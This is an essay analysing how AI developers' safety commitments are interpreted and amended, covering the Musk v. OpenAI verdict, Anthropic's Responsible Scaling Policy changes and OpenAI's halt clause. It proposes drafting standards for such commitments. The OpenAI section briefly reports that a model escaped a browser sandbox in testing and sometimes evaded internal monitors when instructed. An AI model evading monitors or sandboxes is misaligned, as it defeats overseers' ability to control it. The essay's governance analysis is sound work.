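Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI might have established whether an AI company can abandon its founding promises. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million when it was a nonprofit, and sued in 2024 over its conversion into a for-profit business. Two claims went to the jury, breach of charitable trust (misuse of assets held for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment.

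On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to sue, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

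So nobody decided whether OpenAI's early statements created a charitable trust, what such a trust would have required, or whether the restructuring violated it. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes a verdict of this kind as being about "timing, not purpose". Neither OpenAI nor its critics can cite the result as proof that the company may change its mission or that founding promises are worthless.

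The reason for the decision still matters for safety commitments. If a company weakens a promise in small steps, nobody may have a strong reason to sue over the first one, and the deadline for challenging the early steps may pass before the full change is obvious. With a dated public record of every change, critics can see when they need to act, and the company can show when critics could have known about each change.

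### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known change to a safety framework on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Many readers, including GovAI, took this as a promise to pause, though GovAI points to an escape clause in a footnote.

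In the first version, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protection. Anthropic said that if it did this, it would also press the US government to act. A reader who skipped the footnote would not have known that the promise to pause was conditional.

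In version 3.0 Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. These safeguards include security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model. Anthropic says it will strive to advance the recommendations but does not promise to meet them alone. It kept some unconditional commitments, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and put other safety goals in its non-binding roadmap. It also dropped its promise that, for a model able to replace an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

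Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If it paused while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

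Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described the main change as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments", which makes it sound partly like a clarification, as though readers had inferred too much. But GovAI notes that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. A rule of contract law holds a promisor to a meaning it knows the other side has adopted. Under that rule, outsiders should treat the change as an amendment.

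The commission's factors don't all favour Anthropic. The company had always said it would revise the policy, which helps its case. But some people relied on the promise, at least by trusting Anthropic more than its rivals, and GovAI reports that some have since lost that trust. As for changed circumstances, Anthropic can cite weak prospects for regulation and the difficulty of reaching the highest security levels. Competition is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had foreseen it and had already written an escape clause for it.

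GovAI's first reaction was rather negative. It worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because disclosing such risks in a report would cause less alarm than breaking a promise to pause. It also complained that Anthropic would still largely judge its own progress, and that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. Its view improved after a closer look. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and the new risk reports covered some internal models and gave the company's reasons for proceeding.

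GovAI defends dropping the promise by comparing it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind as a result, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. Dropping the promise openly looks better than using the escape clause. But Anthropic could also have kept a narrower promise, such as a pause of fixed length or one that ended when an outside body confirmed that a rival had gone ahead without similar safeguards. GovAI suggests smaller unconditional commitments, including minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys its most capable models. The argument about honesty also supports letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, at least as much as it supports removing the consequences of crossing it.

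Anthropic made the change in a numbered version and explained the main parts. It did not explain why it had removed radiological and nuclear risks, or references to cyber operations. GovAI could only guess that Anthropic now considered the danger lower. It is harder to say whether the rewrite also released Anthropic from a duty. Anthropic had not declared that any model met the old threshold for replacing a researcher, but in the same month it admitted that ruling out one of its thresholds had become uncomfortably subjective. If it could no longer rule out the old threshold for a model it already had, it should have written the affirmative case for that model before dropping the requirement.

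An earlier change came even closer to its deadline. In May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. The change may have been sensible, because stopping determined employees with access to a model's weights is very hard. But Anthropic must have known when it made the change that the standard was about to apply.

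### OpenAI's promise to "halt further development"

OpenAI left its own written promise to pause in place, and in August 2026 it had to work out what that promise meant. The table in its Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" when a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

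OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that level for Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so it wasn't simply the halt described in the framework. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

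OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. Among other things, the model had built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. According to *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026), the safeguards included stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and an alignment test that a model had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI also reported that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to.

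The commitment could mean that the halt had to last until the safeguards were in operation, or only until OpenAI had written them down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) took the first reading, reporting that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards "in place". But in ordinary English, to specify something is to describe it in detail, and a builder can specify a fire door without installing it. In the rows for High capability, OpenAI wrote that it would "require" safeguards, and its use of "specify" instead for Critical suggests a different meaning.

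The earlier text supports the same reading. In the 2023 version, OpenAI said it would develop a model further only if its score after safeguards was "high" or below. A written plan could not have met that condition, because the score depended on what the safeguards achieved. In 2025, OpenAI replaced this rule with a halt that lasts until safeguards are "specified", and it seems to have chosen an easier condition.

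Even after the halt is lifted, another provision limits further work. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while OpenAI is developing a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Together, the two provisions mean that OpenAI must stop until it has written the standard and may then continue only while adequate safeguards are operating. This reading gives each provision an effect. It also fits the purpose, because a written standard protects people only when someone applies it.

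OpenAI can argue that it met the first requirement almost at once. On 7 August it was already sorting Astra work by whether the work met "strengthened security control requirements", so it must have had some requirements to sort by. But eleven days later it said it had spent weeks defining them. The framework has an appendix with examples for High but doesn't specify what a Critical standard contains, so an outsider can't tell whether the August requirements were a Critical standard or just a stricter version of the old one. The public record therefore doesn't establish either a breach of the halt clause or compliance with it. For the large run, OpenAI held itself to the more demanding reading, since it restarted that run only after the new requirements "were put in place".

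OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't do so in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a framework to codify the new practices was still in progress. "We expect" is a forecast, so OpenAI didn't break a promise. But it had to manage its first Critical model with rules it announced in blog posts as it went along. If the eventual framework defines the Critical standard as whatever OpenAI did in August, the new definition can't prove that OpenAI complied with the old text.

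### A rule for changing a commitment

The cases about arbitration, pensions and treaties suggest much the same rule for a company that wants to weaken a safety commitment. The company should publish the new wording before it takes effect and explain what has changed to justify it. It should keep a dated log of the old and new wording of each commitment and leave earlier versions online. The new wording should not excuse anything the company has already done, or apply to a model for which the old duty may already have arisen.

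The last condition needs a test that the company can't control by putting off an awkward decision. Let p be the day it publishes the weaker wording, n the notice period in days, and e the first day on which it had reason to think a model might trigger the old duty. The weaker wording should apply to that model only if

p + n ≤ e.

Suppose n is 30. Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, so the change would have come too late for that model. If OpenAI had weakened its halt clause on 7 August, the change would have been too late for Astra even with no notice period, because the company already had the model's test results. Thirty days is short compared with the six months that Pacific Bell's managers received. But only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first announcement about Astra and the model's release, so a rule based on the release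 date alone could let a company change its promise after seeing the evidence.

California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can explain a change after making it. The law doesn't specify which version governs in the meantime, though a court should hesitate to apply a version the public hasn't seen.

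Such a rule would delay corrections to bad policies only briefly. This matters because safety frameworks contain mistakes, and GovAI doubts that the current ones will remain fit for purpose as models improve. Anthropic's old three-month testing schedule, for example, needed replacing. Under the rule, Anthropic could have announced the change, waited a month, and applied the new schedule to later models.

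A company also doesn't need to wait before making a commitment stricter. When it adds one safeguard and removes another, as Anthropic did in version 3.0, it may claim that the package is stricter overall. Outsiders should still expect notice of the removal, because the company would otherwise decide for itself whether the exchange was fair.

Some emergencies can't wait a month, and a company can prepare for these by writing the exception in advance. OpenAI's framework has an exception that applies if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it rigorously confirms the rival's conduct, finds that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledges the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of these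 conditions, but readers at least know them beforehand.

A company will sometimes still have to follow a rule it now thinks is wrong, because the rule already covers a particular model. If following the rule would be dangerous, the company should depart from it openly, record the departure as a breach, and explain why. Anthropic did something similar in 2024 when it listed its late evaluations among its own shortfalls. If a company instead hides a breach by changing the rule, readers can't judge whether the breach was sensible enough to forgive.

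## Standards for commitments that can be audited

Readers can use a dated log to find which wording applied on a given day, but they can still disagree about what it required. An order of steps for reading existing commitments and a list of what new ones should specify might reduce such disagreements. No court, legislature or company has adopted either proposal. Both are inferences from the legal doctrines and from disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, and another reader could reasonably draw different ones.

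### An order for reading existing commitments

A reader should start with the version of the commitment in force when the company acted, and ask what an informed member of the public would have taken the words to mean, given the definitions, the rest of the document and anything the company had said publicly by then. This is often enough to settle the meaning, as with a promise to publish a report by a certain date. But people overestimate how many others share their reading, so anyone who finds a disputed clause obvious should first ask a few people with no stake in the answer how they read it.

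If the text of a commitment allows two meanings, the reader should then consider its purpose. Treaty lawyers would consider purpose alongside the words from the start, but considering it only when the text is ambiguous stops a reader with strong views about AI from using it to overturn a clear clause.

A technical standard usually helps more with a vague word than the commitment's purpose does, because the purpose can't supply a missing number. The company's own judgement also deserves some deference, but only on technical questions, and only if it is honest, consistent, reasonable in its conclusion and supported by reasons recorded at the time. A company that wants to explain what its words mean can do so in the text of the commitment.

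If a careful reader could still find two distinct meanings in a commitment, the doubt should count against the company. If the doubt is about where a vague word's boundary lies, the verdict should usually be "cannot be determined". An auditor can still reach a verdict when the conduct is far from any plausible boundary. For example, a company that ran no tests and installed no safeguards did not have adequate ones under any plausible reading of "adequate".

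"Cannot be determined" is also the right verdict when the wording is clear but the evidence is secret. The reader should say whether unclear wording or secret evidence led to the verdict, because a company can fix the first by rewriting the commitment and the second by disclosing more. The company has not shown that it complied in either case.

The order changes when the state wants to impose a penalty. Fair notice then has to come before the canon against the drafter, so that a court considers only readings that a careful author would have seen. If the result is undetermined, a journalist can report that nobody knows whether the company kept its promise, but a court has to rule for someone, and the company wins if the state hasn't proved its case.

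| Issue | Public verdict | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Which text counts | Any published commitment | Only documents and statements that the law covers |
| Two possible meanings | Purpose first, then doubt counts against the company | The same, but only for readings a careful author would have seen |
| The company's judgement | Some weight on technical questions | The same, and honesty may also reduce the penalty |
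| Boundary of a vague word | Cannot be determined, except in clear cases | No penalty, except in clear cases |
| Secret evidence | Cannot be determined until the company discloses it | The state must obtain it and prove a breach |

### Ten things a commitment should specify

Most of the disputes over AI companies' promises began because the company left out something that a forecasting question or an ordinary commercial contract would have included. Drafters can use these omissions as a checklist.

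| Part | Question it answers | A commitment that left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who must do it? | OpenAI's pledge of computing power, which one team or many might have used |
| Act | What must they do? | OpenAI's promise to halt until it has "specified" safeguards |
| Trigger | When does the duty begin? | OpenAI's misalignment safeguards, which may or may not depend on autonomy |
| Deadline | By when? | The White House promise to publish safety reports |
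| Measure | How much is enough? | "Acceptable levels" of risk |
| Evidence | What would show it, and who can see that? | Anthropic's finding on automated research, with most of the best evidence redacted |
| Decider | Who rules on compliance? | Anthropic's procedural review, which may or may not be free to reject the company's own interpretation |
| Exceptions | When does the duty not apply? | Anthropic's old promise to pause, with its exception in a footnote |
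| Amendment rule | When can the wording change? | Anthropic's security standard, narrowed eight days before it first applied |
| Default | What happens if the answer is unclear? | OpenAI's use of GPT-5.3-Codex without a robust test for autonomy |

A default for disputed cases matters most when a model is dangerous, because without one the company can go ahead while the dispute continues. Before publishing a commitment, the drafter should ask whether someone who knew every future fact could apply it, and should have independent readers try applying it to some hard hypothetical cases.

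### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The pledge of computing power that Florida cites against OpenAI dates from July 2023, when the company set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The pledge has a percentage, a base and a period, which makes it more precise than most safety promises, yet people could not agree on what it required.

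Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by then could do 100 units of work a year. The table shows how much work would go to alignment research under each reading. The last row assumes that OpenAI's total capacity doubles every year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
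| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

Many people remember the pledge in the sense of the last reading, but the phrase "secured to date" rules that reading out. The difference is large, since under the first reading alignment research would get only 0.6 per cent of OpenAI's capacity in the fourth year.

The other three readings all caused confusion inside the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody told the team which reading applied. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the computing power secured by July 2023. It got its share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more.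 OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew, a business technology newsletter, relayed a later New Yorker report that the team received 1 or 2 per cent, the same figure that Florida alleges, and that this was on the oldest hardware.

Those figures fall well short of 20 units a year, and probably of 5. They fit the back-loaded reading, under which most of the work would not be due until the year ending in July 2027. That reading has some support in OpenAI's plan, even though it sounds like an excuse. The company meant to build an automated alignment researcher first and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work.

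The words alone support two readings. Dedicating a fifth of an office building to a charity for four years would mean a fifth of the building the whole time, and chips are rather like a building. But OpenAI wrote "over", not "for", which suggests an amount used up gradually. The purpose doesn't clearly favour either reading, since research needs computing power throughout but may need most of it late. Because a careful reader could find both meanings, the doubt should count against OpenAI, and the commitment should be read as 20 units every year.

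Even then, the shortage that Kahn's sources described doesn't prove a breach. OpenAI dedicated the computing power to a problem, not to a team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". Other teams may have used some of it, and OpenAI hasn't said how much. On the public evidence, OpenAI probably fell short in the first year, and only its own records could show otherwise. That evidence would not be enough for Florida to win on this point in court.

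A company can measure such a share once it fixes the base and the period. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. Readers can tell what the percentage refers to, although one week chosen by the company may not be typical and the base leaves out the computing power used to serve customers.

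With all ten parts, OpenAI's pledge might have read like this:

> In every quarter from October 2023 to September 2027, OpenAI will use for alignment research at least 20 per cent of the computing capacity it had secured by 31 July 2023. Capacity means processing hours, weighted by chip speed, on chips that OpenAI owned or had contracted to use by that date. If a supplier fails to deliver chips, OpenAI may subtract their hours. Alignment research means projects on a public list approved by the board's safety committee, and excludes routine product testing. Within 30 days of each quarter's end, OpenAI will publish its figures and give the usage logs to an outside accounting firm, which will decide whether OpenAI met the target. OpenAI may lower the target only for quarters that begin at least 90 days after it announces the change. If the firm cannot establish the figure, the quarter counts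 as missed, and OpenAI will make up the hours in the next one.

This wording is much longer than the original commitment, and OpenAI might have offered only 5 per cent once it saw what 20 per cent would require. But researchers deciding whether to join the team would still have learned more from a firm 5 per cent than from an uncertain 20.

### Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk

OpenAI's frameworks also rely on safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk. No single number could replace that phrase for every danger, so a drafter should take one danger at a time. For a model that might help people make biological weapons, the promise could be:

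> OpenAI will not give the public access to a model rated High in biology until an outside laboratory has made 3,000 attempts to obtain prohibited help from it and none has succeeded. The laboratory will test the model with the safeguards OpenAI intends to release. It will follow a protocol published at least 30 days earlier, decide whether each attempt succeeded, and publish the count before release. OpenAI may give earlier access to vetted researchers under contract. If OpenAI changes to an easier test, that test will apply only to models that OpenAI, at the end of the notice period for the change, had no reason to expect to reach High. If the laboratory cannot finish or the parties dispute the count, OpenAI will not release the model.

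The number 3,000 is only an illustration. If none of 3,000 independent attempts succeeds, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. This specifies the tolerable risk and the required confidence, which companies usually leave unspecified when they write "adequate". Someone still has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough, given that a patient attacker might try 10,000 times.

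The new promise also covers less than the old one. OpenAI promised to reduce the risk of severe harm, but the laboratory measures only how often a filter fails against the attacks included in the test. A model could pass and still be dangerous if someone used a new method of attack.

### A promise to publish a plan

In the Superalignment announcement, OpenAI also wrote that it was "planning to share more on our roadmap in the future". Nobody could ever show that it had broken this promise, if it was one. A single extra sentence would count as "more", and the future never runs out. A deadline alone isn't enough either, as xAI's draft with its blank thresholds showed. A better version would specify the contents:

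> By 31 December 2023, OpenAI will publish the Superalignment team's current research plan on its website. For each line of research, the plan will name the person responsible, the next expected result and its date, and a finding that would lead OpenAI to abandon the work. OpenAI may leave out details that would help an attacker, but will mark each omission and show the omitted details to an outside reviewer named in advance. Within 30 days, the reviewer will publish a decision on whether every item is present and every omission is justified. OpenAI may postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if it announces this by 30 November. If the reviewer cannot decide, OpenAI will state on the same page that it has not yet published the plan.

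The reviewer would check only whether the plan is complete, so OpenAI could satisfy every item with a poor plan that its researchers ignored.

### When precision makes a promise worse

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of precise rules and general standards. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature decides beforehand how fast people may drive, while a ban on driving "unreasonably fast" is a standard because a court decides afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are more likely to obey a rule if they can find out at little expense what it requires.

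A precise rule is therefore worth writing if people will apply it often enough. If precision adds D to the cost of drafting and saves s each time someone applies the rule, it pays for itself after D/s uses. For example, if a good test costs $2 million more to design than the word "adequate" and saves $100,000 in argument and expert advice per use, it pays for itself after twenty uses. Staff, auditors and officials in three states might together apply it that often over a few models. A rule for a danger that may never arise is harder to justify on cost alone.

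Kaplow also separates when to fix a requirement from how detailed to make it. People who call a rule crude are often objecting to its simplicity, which a drafter can sometimes address by adding detail, such as different limits for public release and for access by vetted laboratories.

Gaming is a more serious problem. Contract scholars use the term "proxy" for a measurable fact that stands in for good performance. Scott and Triantis (2006) point out in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* that someone whose duty depends on a single proxy has a reason to satisfy it and ignore everything else. In their baseball example, teams keep detailed statistics but seldom pay a player for each home run, because he might try for one when the team needs something else. Bonuses for joining the All-Star Team are more common, since experts judge the player's whole performance. Scott and Triantis add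 that manipulating the evidence may be cheaper than performing. A vague standard makes this harder because nobody knows which evidence a court will consider most important.

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general contains both precise and vague terms. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI had a year to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of OpenAI's governance, concludes that this met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The critics may be right about the intent, but the precise term did produce another independent director, and anyone can verify that. The agreement also requires the nonprofit to staff and resource its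 safety committee properly. The *Report Card* reports only that outside watchdogs have questioned whether the nonprofit has met this vaguer duty.

Precise rules also become outdated. Scott and Triantis describe a long-term contract under which Gulf Oil sold jet fuel to Eastern Air Lines at a price linked to a published figure for crude oil. After government regulation in the 1970s, the figure no longer followed the market price, and in 1975 a court declined to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have added "or any other appropriate index" after naming the figure. A company that names an AI benchmark should expect the same problem sooner, because models may master a benchmark within a year. California's law has a similar weakness, since it uses the amount of computing in training as a proxy for danger, and better methods may produce a dangerous model with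 less computing.

A simplified model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, suggests that a company can fix a promise about effort earlier than a promise about a test score. The modelled company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. It loses little by committing to one of the fixed shares tested before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless safety research also makes models more capable. This exception is important because alignment research often does so.

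### Why businesses sometimes prefer vague terms

A contract to buy a company usually lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale is complete. Commentators have urged lawyers to replace the phrase with a numerical test, such as a set percentage fall in revenue, but most contracts keep the vague wording. Choi and Triantis (2010) argue in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that the vague wording does more than save drafting time, since a revenue threshold is easy to write. Revenue is an imperfect guide to whether a business has deteriorated, and a court that looks at all the evidence may judge this more accurately.

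Choi and Triantis also argue that the cost of going to court can screen out bad claims. If the buyer withdraws, the seller will sue only if it expects to gain. If S is at stake and a lawsuit costs C, its chance of winning must be greater than C/S. Suppose S is $100 million, a seller whose business is sound would win 70 per cent of the time, and one whose business has collapsed would win 10 per cent of the time. If a lawsuit costs $20 million, only the first seller sues. At $5 million both would sue, and at $80 million neither would. Within the right range, the cost deters only the bad claim, because the seller knows the true state of its business.

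This argument is much weaker for safety commitments. The seller in an acquisition has a lot to lose, knows the facts and can sue. The public also has a lot to lose from a dangerous model, but it doesn't know the facts and can't sue for penalties under SB 53. The attorney general can sue, but doesn't know beforehand whether the safeguards worked. The buyer and seller in an acquisition also negotiate the vague term, whereas an AI company usually chooses its own.

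Lawyers also use vagueness to gain an advantage for their clients. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, begins by asking whether the vague term would give the client "a material strategic advantage", and recommends it if so. This is sensible advice for a lawyer representing one side, but it gives the other side good reason to be suspicious of vague terms. If the other considerations favour precision, but a precise term alone would contain serious errors or be easy to evade, Thomas later suggests using a vague term with precise illustrations.

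Precise drafting may also deter companies from promising anything, and nobody knows how often it would. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring the ten parts in every large developer's framework, so that being clear would not put a company at a disadvantage. They would still have to decide how much companies must promise, because a company could fill in all ten parts and commit to very little.

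### A precise minimum and a general duty

A company can answer much of the objection by combining a precise minimum with a general duty. In the promise about biological weapons, the laboratory's test would be the minimum, and OpenAI could add:

> OpenAI will not release the model unless it passes the test. Even if it passes, OpenAI will hold it back if a reasonable expert with OpenAI's information would expect the safeguards to fail against foreseeable misuse. Before release, OpenAI will publish its reasons, and a standing outside panel will decide whether such an expert could accept them. If the panel finds that the test no longer measures the danger, it will choose another, and OpenAI will release further High models only if they pass the new test.

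The minimum stops OpenAI from arguing that a failed test was good enough. The general duty makes gaming the test less attractive, because tuning the model to the laboratory's attacks wouldn't satisfy a panel that could look for other weaknesses. The duty also lets the panel replace an outdated test, a power the court in the jet fuel case thought it lacked.

The sentence about passing the test is essential because courts usually let a specific term outweigh a general one. Without it, a company could argue that the test defines the whole duty. When businesses include no general standard, Scott and Triantis would go further and have courts treat the omission as an instruction to apply only the precise terms.

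The minimum and the general duty also suit different consequences. A company knows exactly what the minimum requires, so the state can fairly penalise it for falling short. A breach of the general duty should mostly be grounds for public criticism or for the panel to delay a release, with penalties only for clear failures. No good test exists for loss of control, so the minimum there would have to concern conduct instead of results. A company could promise, for example, to let outside reviewers see its monitoring logs before its staff use a new model widely.

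This design can block considerably more models that have adequate safeguards. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that companies propose to release 100 models, of which 20 have inadequate safeguards. The test alone wrongly clears 5 of the 20 and wrongly blocks 4 of the other 80. A panel then reviews the models that passed and catches 3 of the 5 inadequate ones, but wrongly blocks 4 more adequate ones. The number of inadequately safeguarded models released falls from 5 to 2, while the number of adequately safeguarded models blocked doubles from 4 to 8. The benefit would be smaller if the panel tended to miss the same dangers as the test.

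Companies would also have to pay for the panel and wait for its decisions, and they would again face some of the uncertainty that precise drafting was meant to remove. These burdens are too great for a promise to publish a report by a certain date, where a rule is enough. They are easier to justify for a promise to hold back a dangerous model, because a company can still release a safe model after a mistaken delay.
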